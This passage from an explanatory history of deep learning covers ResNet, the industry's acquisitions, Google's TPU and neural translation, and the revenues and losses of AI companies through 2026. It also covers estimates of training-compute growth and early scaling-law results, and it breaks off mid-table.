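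Adding still more layers at first made networks worse. The error rose on the training images as well as on new ones, so overfitting could not be the reason; the deeper networks were simply harder to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, solved this at Microsoft with shortcut connections. In an ordinary network, a group of layers has to compute its whole output from the input x. In a residual network, or ResNet, it computes only a correction F(x), and the shortcut adds the input back:

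output = x + F(x)

If the extra layers aren't useful, training can push their output, F(x), towards zero, so the input passes through unchanged. With this method, Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as VGG. Their winning entry again averaged several networks.

Computation grew along with depth. The 152-layer ResNet needs about 11 billion operations per image, at least eight times as many as AlexNet. VGG needed even more operations than ResNet but was less accurate, so better design also accounted for part of the gain. Because the contest did not limit compute, its results cannot show how much of the gain came from design.

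A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this test, and Microsoft's researchers said in 2015 that their system had surpassed human performance. That was a fair description of the scores, but the test covered only one task with a fixed list of 1,000 labels. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when little error remained.

### The competition for researchers

Google was experimenting with very large image networks before the contest. In June 2012, Quoc Le, Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and others at Google and Stanford reported training a network with about a billion connections on 10 million still images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The images had no labels, and the network learned by finding compact descriptions from which it could reconstruct them. One of its units nevertheless came to respond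 strongly to cats' faces, which made the experiment famous. A few months later, AlexNet took nearly the opposite approach, learning from labelled images on two gaming graphics cards.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, in 2012 and put it up for auction. Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind, then a young London firm that hoped to build general artificial intelligence, took part, and that Google paid $44 million. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, which announced the sale on 12 March 2013, said that the parties had not disclosed the terms. Metz called the price one of the hardest facts in the book to establish and said that several people directly involved had confirmed the account of the auction.

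Google was paying mainly for three people. They had already described the network in a paper and released their GPU software for anyone to use, and the hardware was cheap. But few researchers had experience making such networks work, and Krizhevsky had spent a year adjusting his, which suggests that much of the skill was not in the paper. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university.

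In the interview, Metz said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had told Alan Eustace, a senior executive, to invest heavily in the technology. Microsoft had seen the speech results in its own laboratory but did not respond on the same scale, which Metz attributed partly to Google's ability to put a speech recogniser straight into Android. Even so, Microsoft released a deep learning product before Google did, bid for DNNresearch, and employed the team that won the contest in 2015. The two companies differed in how much they were willing to spend and how soon.

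Other companies set up laboratories under well-known researchers. Baidu opened an institute for deep learning in 2013 and hired Ng the following year. Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would lead its new research centre, and Amazon also had a new machine learning laboratory (Marginally Interesting blog, 2014).

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, which had bid against it for Hinton's company, DNNresearch. The price was $650 million, according to a tianpan.co summary (2026) of Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind. This was about 15 times what Google had paid for DNNresearch, though DeepMind had many more researchers. Neither company had a significant product on the market, so Google was again paying for research staff and what they might build.

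## How did deep learning become a large business?

For several years after the 2012 contest, companies made money from deep learning mainly by improving products they already had. From 2020 they also sold access to general models, and this became a large business of its own. Anthropic, one of the sellers, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Photo search

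Google put a network like AlexNet into a product within about seven months of the contest. On 23 May 2013, it announced that people could search their own photos by what was in them (Google, 2013). Personal photos rarely have captions or useful file names, so the text-based methods used for web image search don't work on them.

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how a Google team trained its networks on about 5,000 web images per label, compared with 1,000 in the contest. On Google's test set, the networks had twice the average precision of other methods the team had tried. Average precision measures how well a search puts the right pictures at the top. The team started with about 2,000 labels and launched with the 1,100 most accurate. The networks also worked on snapshots, which look quite different from carefully composed web images, so Google didn't need a large labelled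 collection of private photos.

Microsoft was using deep learning in Bing image search by November 2013. According to Wang's *Deep Learning for Image Understanding in Bing*, older methods based on colours and edges could match a motorcycle with a waterfall, while the network's matches showed the same kind of object. Both services were free, so they provide little evidence of what people would pay for.

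### Why Google built its own chip

Once millions of people use a network, running it can cost more than training it. Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran on spare capacity in its data centres at almost no cost. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centres to run speech recognition with deep networks if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

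Google bought GPUs for training and started an urgent project to make its own chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The team designed, built and deployed it in 15 months, and it has run in Google's data centres since 2015.

The chip does little except multiply matrices. Its core is a grid of 256 × 256 units, and in every clock cycle each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip runs at 700 million cycles per second, which gives its peak speed:

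65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

An 8-bit multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, and 8 bits are usually precise enough once training is over. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs move across it from unit to unit, so the chip reads its memory less often, which also saves energy.

The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel server processor or an Nvidia K80 GPU when running Google's own neural networks. The comparison somewhat favoured the TPU. Google left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the memory error protection it required, and it ran the K80 without its higher-speed mode.

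### Ranking, recommendation and advertising

Jouppi and colleagues also list what Google used the chips for in July 2016. Plain fully connected networks, including RankBrain, which helps rank search results, accounted for 61% of the use. LSTMs, including part of Google Translate, accounted for 29%. Convolutional networks, the kind that had won the image contest, accounted for only 5%. These are shares of computing, not revenue, but image recognition was clearly a small part of Google's commercial work with neural networks.

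Ranking matters commercially because better predictions can raise revenue directly. When an advertiser pays per click, the website's average income from showing an ad is

bid per click × probability of a click

Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and another bids $1, and the true chances of a click are 1% and 3%. On average, the first ad earns 2 cents per showing and the second earns 3 cents. If a model estimates both chances at 2%, the site will show the first ad and lose a third of the possible income. Networks similarly recommend videos by predicting which ones a person is likely to watch, and more viewing leaves room for more ads. YouTube was using deep networks for this by 2016.

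Advertising brought Google's parent company, Alphabet, $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That was 64% of its revenue. The accounts do not show how much revenue better prediction added, so the commercial value of deep learning in these older products is hard to measure.

### Google's neural translation system

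Google's older translation software split a sentence into phrases, found likely translations for them and combined these into the most probable result. In 2016, Google began to replace it with a deep network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes two stacks of eight LSTM layers. One stack turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, and the other writes the translation one piece at a time. An attention step between them gives more weight to the parts of the source that matter for the next piece.

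Earlier neural translators were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google's system split rare words into common pieces, favoured translations that covered the whole sentence, and used 8-bit arithmetic and TPUs for speed.

People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences for each language pair, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | Older system | Neural system | Human | Reported improvement |
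|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the raters gave scores and did not count errors. The percentages match the share of the gap between the older system and human translators that the network closed:

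(neural − older) ÷ (human − older)

The network closed only 25–49% of the gap between the older system's score and a perfect 6. That standard is probably too strict, since the human translations also scored well below 6. The test was fairly easy, using single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues left longer texts for later. Still, the network beat the older system by a wide margin in all six translation directions.

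The gain took a lot of computing. Training a basic model on a public English–French collection took about six days on 96 GPUs, or 576 GPU-days, compared with 10 to 12 GPU-days for AlexNet. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public ones.

### From one task to many

Each of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested had between 5 million and 100 million weights and was part of a particular application. To add another feature, a company had to collect new examples, train another network and build it into a product. This suited companies like Google, which already had the users, data and researchers.

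GPT-3 made a different business possible because it could do many tasks without further training. The user describes the task in the prompt (the text given to the model) or includes a few examples. To sort customers' emails, a developer could give GPT-3 three correctly labeled emails followed by a new one, and the model would label the new one. In June 2020, OpenAI opened a programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software could send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI ran the model and charged by the amount of text. Customers needed no training data or GPUs of their own.

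A general model costs much more to train than a network that only labels photos, but its developer can spread the cost over many uses. A $100 million training run adds 10 cents to the cost of each request if there are a billion requests, and a tenth of a cent if there are 100 billion. An improvement to the model can also benefit all its uses at once. Developers therefore have more reason to pay for a large training run when the model is general.

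Coding assistants were an early success. GitHub Copilot, which used a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code, suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. Microsoft's GitHub released a preview in 2021 and began charging $10 a month in 2022. Newer coding agents read a whole project, change files, run tests and try again, which uses many more tokens per request. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) credits Anthropic's coding tool with helping the company overtake OpenAI in sales in 2026.

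Anthropic charges most customers by use. The prospectus for its public share sale calls this "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers use the models for tasks such as coding, research and analysis. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier.

ChatGPT brought general models to the public by letting people use one without writing software. OpenAI released it for free on 30 November 2022, using a model from the GPT-3.5 series that it had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It added a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. PYMNTS reports that by autumn 2026 ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. The rest pay nothing, but every answer they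 get uses computing power. OpenAI introduced advertising in 2026 to earn money from them as well.

### How the business paid for computing

Nvidia's accounts show how much money went into chips. Its financial years end in January.

| Financial year | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.34 billion |
| 2017 | $0.83 billion |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion |

The first two figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, which attributes record sales at the end of that year partly to demand for deep learning training. The last comes from Nvidia (2026). Revenue grew about 570-fold in ten years, or 1.9× a year on average. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, up from $51.2 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), $60.1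 billion of this came from "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres.

Google and Microsoft could pay for chips out of the profits of older products. The new laboratories could not, so they raised money on the promise of better models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a year before OpenAI opened its API. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic and supplied the cloud computing for its models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports. The figures that Financial Express gives from the prospectus show how far Anthropic's spending ran ahead of its sales at first:

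| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.04 |

Anthropic also reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this was mostly an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. The operating loss is a better measure of how the business performed.

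### Revenue and losses in late 2026

The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026, or for the quarter to 25 October in Nvidia's case.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Google Cloud (part of Alphabet) | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
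| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and the Alphabet figures are from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet also said its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half from the second quarter to the third, but then stopped growing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The report attributes much of the slowdown to a weak reception for the GPT-6.2 model.

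Annualised revenue is an estimate of yearly revenue based on current sales, not the money received over a year. OpenAI calculates it by adding a yearly projection of recent usage to revenue from current subscriptions. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $10 billion by four gives only $40 billion a year, which understates the annual rate at the end of the quarter because sales were higher then than at the beginning.

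In late September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), this higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make the company easier to compare with Anthropic. The table may therefore exaggerate Anthropic's lead, but adding $5 billion to OpenAI's figure would close only a quarter of the $20 billion gap.

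### Does the spending pay?

Alphabet expected to spend $195–205 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Much of this goes into data centres and chips. In the third quarter, it spent $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was −$9.1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row and that Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) puts the company's long-term commitments at $1.08 trillion.

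People who defend the spending point to demand. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed Google Cloud's growth to "enormous demand" for AI infrastructure and services. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's cloud GPUs were sold out. Both executives had products to sell, but Google Cloud's results support their claims. Its revenue doubled in a year and its operating profit tripled, so it was not simply cutting prices to win customers.

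That profit does not yet include most of the cost of the new equipment, because companies spread it over the years they expect to use the equipment. If Alphabet wrote off one quarter's spending of $51.4 billion evenly over five years, for example, only $2.6 billion would count against profit in each quarter. Spending in 2026 will reduce profits for years, whether or not demand keeps growing.

Critics doubt that final customers will pay enough. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, equal to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about the same time. The gap overstates the problem, because chips last for several years and also run search, advertising and other companies' models. But the revenues of the companies in the table also overlap, so adding them up would count the same demand more than once. When a customer pays Anthropic, part of the money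 can go to Google Cloud for computing, and part of that can go to Nvidia for chips. Some of the laboratories' payments also come from investors, not sales.

OpenAI is the hardest case to defend. It has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, 15 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. If all of this falls due from 2027 to 2030, its revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year just to match the total, with nothing left for staff or other expenses. Revenue grew much faster than that in the third quarter, but far more slowly in the next two months. The company says that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at the current rate but only about a sixth of the commitments.

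Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) argues that investors finance the industry based on revenue growth rather than current revenue, so flat revenue is a serious problem even at $50 billion. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by 7%, which is consistent with this argument. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* cautions that even a prolonged slowdown would not necessarily cause demand for chips to collapse. Two flat months after a disappointing model are also weak evidence about the whole industry, especially when Anthropic had nearly covered its operating costs on higher sales. But they show how quickly a company can fall behind when it has already promised to spend the revenue it expects.

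## How fast has training compute grown?

Nvidia's sales show how much companies spent on chips, but not how much computing went into any one model. Developers often keep that figure secret, so researchers estimate it, and an estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even so, most long-run measurements find that training compute has grown 4–5× a year since about 2010, up from about 1.5× a year in the decades before.

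### How researchers estimate training compute

AlexNet's paper gives enough detail to use both methods of estimation introduced earlier: counting operations, and multiplying chips, training time, peak speed and utilisation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of a 2018 post on compute trends, compares the results. By the layer sizes given earlier, AlexNet takes about 725 million steps per image, each worth 2 FLOP, and the backward pass triples the work:

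1.2 million images × 90 passes × 725 million steps × 2 × 3 = 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

For the hardware method, OpenAI assumed that the two graphics cards ran at 33% of their peak speed for 5.5 days, or about 475,000 seconds:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two results differ by only about 5%. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, the hardware method gave a result over 40% higher than counting operations did. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2–3.

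Missing details can add larger errors. Google published the training time of its 2016 translation system only for a public data set. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the compute for the public data set by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, so its estimate could be about three times too high or too low.

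Utilisation is often a guess too. The usual figure is 30–50%, but in a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating text. As developers do more reinforcement learning, chip-hours become a less reliable guide to FLOP.

For some models, developers publish neither the size nor the chip-hours used in training. Epoch AI estimates the compute for these models from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also assumes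 that more compute leads to higher scores, so its estimates can't be used as evidence for that, and Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of any study of the question.

Later information can change an estimate of training compute a lot. Epoch AI first put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. In a later list, Epoch AI more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5, to 2.1 × 10²⁶, and cut its estimate for Grok 3 to 3.5 × 10²⁶.

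Such errors affect growth rates much less when the rates are measured over long periods. If the last estimate in a ten-year comparison is three times too high, the calculated yearly growth factor will be about 12% too high (the tenth root of 3 is about 1.12), so true growth of 4.5× a year would look like 5.0×. Over two years, the same error would make it look like 7.8×.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

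OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have given only about 7-fold growth over the same period.

OpenAI attributed most of the increase to the use of more chips. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. Most large projects used one to eight GPUs from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Larger batches, faster connections between chips, and Google's TPUs then made even larger runs practical.

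This pace did not last. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the 2020 model trained with the most compute, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model by then would have used nearly 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI's rate overstated long-run growth because it covered only about five years and ended with an exceptional system, AlphaGo Zero. The system learned by playing against itself, and Epoch AI noted in a 2024 analysis that most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI now lists its training compute as 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of the total implied by OpenAI's growth factor, perhaps because the new figure leaves out the simulated games. Compute grew by 4.2× a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero using this lower figure, compared with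 12× using OpenAI's.

OpenAI's small sample of 15 systems was a lesser problem. Sevilla and colleagues had 31 systems for nearly the same years and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, or 4.5 months (6.3× a year) when they left out the systems with unusually high compute. Growth was unusually fast between 2012 and 2017, but not quite as fast as OpenAI estimated.

### Seventy years of training compute

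Sevilla and colleagues plotted 121 systems published between 1952 and 2022. They chose systems that had advanced the state of the art and were also notable in some other way, such as being cited more than 1,000 times. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Period and systems | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 21.3 months | 17–29 months | 1.5× |
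| 2010–2022, regular-scale systems | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale systems | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | 2.3× |

The ranges come from fitting the trend 1,000 times to random samples of the systems, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two. They therefore allow for errors in the estimates as well as for the choice of systems. The early trend is based on only 19 systems, but OpenAI separately found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012.

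Moving the start of the fast period from 2010 to 2012, the year of AlexNet, changes the doubling time for all systems only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

The third row of the table is less certain. Sevilla and colleagues argue that large companies began a separate trend in late 2015, when DeepMind's first AlphaGo used far more compute than other systems of its time. Fitting a single line through both groups makes this jump look like faster growth, which would help explain OpenAI's result. As evidence, they note that compute for regular-scale systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. But they first picked the large-scale systems by eye and then set a threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the division. There may instead be a single trend that slowed after 2017.

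The sample also favours published work. Companies may have trained large models without announcing them, and papers rarely report failed or preliminary runs.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

Epoch AI has continued the database that Sevilla and colleagues started. It reports that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010. Its fit to 428 of these models gives a slightly higher rate of 4.7× (90% range 4.3–5.2×). For frontier language models since 2020, it reports growth of 5× a year (range 4–6×).

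The first rate covers models trained with very different amounts of compute. In July 2025, xAI published Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and two days later the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, trained with 3.0 × 10²⁴. Both count as notable, but Grok 4 took about 170 times as much compute. A trend among notable models can therefore change when smaller models become more or less common, even if the largest ones keep growing at the same rate.

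Epoch AI's 2024 analysis shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the choice of models and dates. A "frontier" model is one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8× |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
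| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0× |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The AlphaGo systems again have a large effect. They raise the trend line around 2017, so growth looks faster before that year and slower afterwards.

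Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started far behind other kinds of model. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in mid-2018, while a Facebook image network published a month earlier had taken almost 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than any earlier model on Epoch AI's current list. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI increased training compute by about 130× a year. It could do this because developers had already completed much larger training runs for other kinds of model. Once language models used the most compute of any kind, further growth required hardware that nobody had yet used for a single run, and the rate fell to about 5× a year.

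For the largest models of recent years, 4–5× a year is therefore the best-supported estimate.

### From AlexNet to Grok 4

The long-run rate can also be calculated from just two models. Epoch AI lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on 30 September 2012 and Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ on 9 July 2025, about 12.8 years later:

5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.06 billion

1.06 billion^(1 ÷ 12.8) ≈ 5.1

Training compute grew about a billion-fold, at a rate of 5.1× a year. This is almost exactly 30 doublings, one every 5.1 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about 84-fold.

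The AlexNet figure is solid, since two methods give similar results. The Grok 4 figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 GPUs is based on vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 5.0 × 10²⁶ figure therefore implies 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%. xAI may have run its chips very efficiently or done part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or the figure may be too high. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute would still have grown 4.8× a year since AlexNet.

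The choice of starting point matters more. Google's first voice search network took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, by the estimate given earlier, and was in use before AlexNet won its contest. From that network to Grok 4, training compute grew 4.3× a year.

Most of the billion-fold increase came from more GPU-hours and faster chips. AlexNet took 264 GPU-hours to train, and Grok 4 took about 930,000 times as many, on chips with over 600 times the peak speed. Higher utilisation would explain the remaining factor of 1.7. Part of the gain in speed came from using 16-bit numbers instead of more precise 32-bit ones. Epoch AI counts operations on both equally, so the billion-fold figure somewhat overstates the growth in computing at the same precision.

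### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured how fast each part of the hardware formula has grown for frontier models since 2018. The doubling times are calculated from Epoch's yearly growth factors.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 16 months |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 20 months |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 24 months |
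| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 5.8 months |

The growth rates of the first three factors multiply to only 3.65× a year. This is lower than the direct measurement because developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the training time for another, so each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models for which all three factors are known, their product grew by 4.27× a year, close to the direct measurement. Utilisation may also have added a little. It grew by about 1.1× a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates.

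Since the factors multiply, their logarithms give their shares of the growth. More chips account for about 40%, longer training for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the five largest models at any time, more chips account for a larger share, 48%. Epoch AI found that training time has grown a little more slowly for the largest language models, by 1.4× a year since 2020.

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use it loosely for computing speed. In that sense, AI chips have kept to it since 2018, getting 1.41× faster each year. Training compute grew at close to this rate before 2010, which suggests that researchers mostly relied on better computers rather than using many more of them or running them for much longer. Over seven years, faster chips alone would have increased training compute about 11-fold, but with more chips and longer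 runs, it grew about 22,000-fold.

### The growth in training costs

Faster chips usually give more computing per dollar, but buying more of them and running them for longer raises costs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0–2.9×. This cost is amortised, so each training run is charged only for the share of the chips' useful life that it uses.

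Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a faster rate of growth in spending, 3.5× a year. That fits its other current figures. If compute grows by 5× a year and each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. But the performance figure covers only the period since 2023, and the gains came unevenly, mostly when buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

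The training costs of GPT-3 and Grok 4 fit the lower rate better. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of about $4.6 million for GPT-3, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at $490 million. Cost rose about 107-fold in just over five years, or 2.5× a year, while compute rose 1,600-fold, so each dollar bought about 15 times as much computing. Both cost estimates are rough, and two models are not enough to decide between the rates.

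Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways, and both gave $490 million. The first multiplied 246 million H100 hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity. Neither estimate includes staff, which Cottier and colleagues found to be, along with chips, one of the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

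## What do scaling laws say, and how were they measured?

Training compute has grown 4–5× a year, and scaling laws describe how much models improve with more compute. They are simple formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. Researchers find them by training many models with the same method, changing only the size, data or compute, and measuring each model's loss. In the best-known early result, ten times the compute lowered a language model's loss by about 11%. Because the method stays the same, these experiments are better evidence than a chart of released models that compute causes improvement.

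### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another:

L = k × C^(−b)

A scaling law for compute can be written as L = kC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and researchers fit the constants k and b to their measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−b), whether the starting point is small or large. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss to 10% of its earlier value if b is 0.5, but only to about 79% if b is 0.05.

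Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k − b × log C

This is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −b. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by equal factors. Researchers can fit the line to small training runs and extend it to estimate the result of a large one.

The line can't stay straight forever, because even a perfect model couldn't fully predict the next word of a text and would still have some loss. Formulas that allow for this add a constant for that minimum loss, and only the loss above it follows a power law.

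### Baidu's experiments with data

Researchers found power laws linking error to the amount of training data as early as 1993, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, tested whether such laws held across deep learning. The team trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on samples of the data, each about twice as large as the one before. For each sample, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of new examples. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

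Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Image recognition | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
| Image recognition | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% |
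| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |

The exponents depend on how researchers measure error, as the two rows for images show, so the table does not prove that images are easier to learn than text. But all the exponents are below 0.5, the lowest value that most earlier theory had predicted, which means that real networks improved more slowly with extra data than the theory implied.

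Better designs lowered the error but barely changed the slope of its line on a logarithmic chart. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had exponents within 1% of each other. Switching to another training algorithm lowered the character model's loss by about 5% across the range, which moved the whole line down without making it steeper.

The straight line fit only part of the range. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. Models of a fixed size also stopped improving once they had enough data, so more data kept helping only if the model grew too. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

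### Kaplan's laws for language models

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to model size and compute. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind the GPT models, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Training compute varied by a factor of about 100 million.

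The loss followed a separate power law for each quantity:

| Quantity | Exponent | Reduction in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
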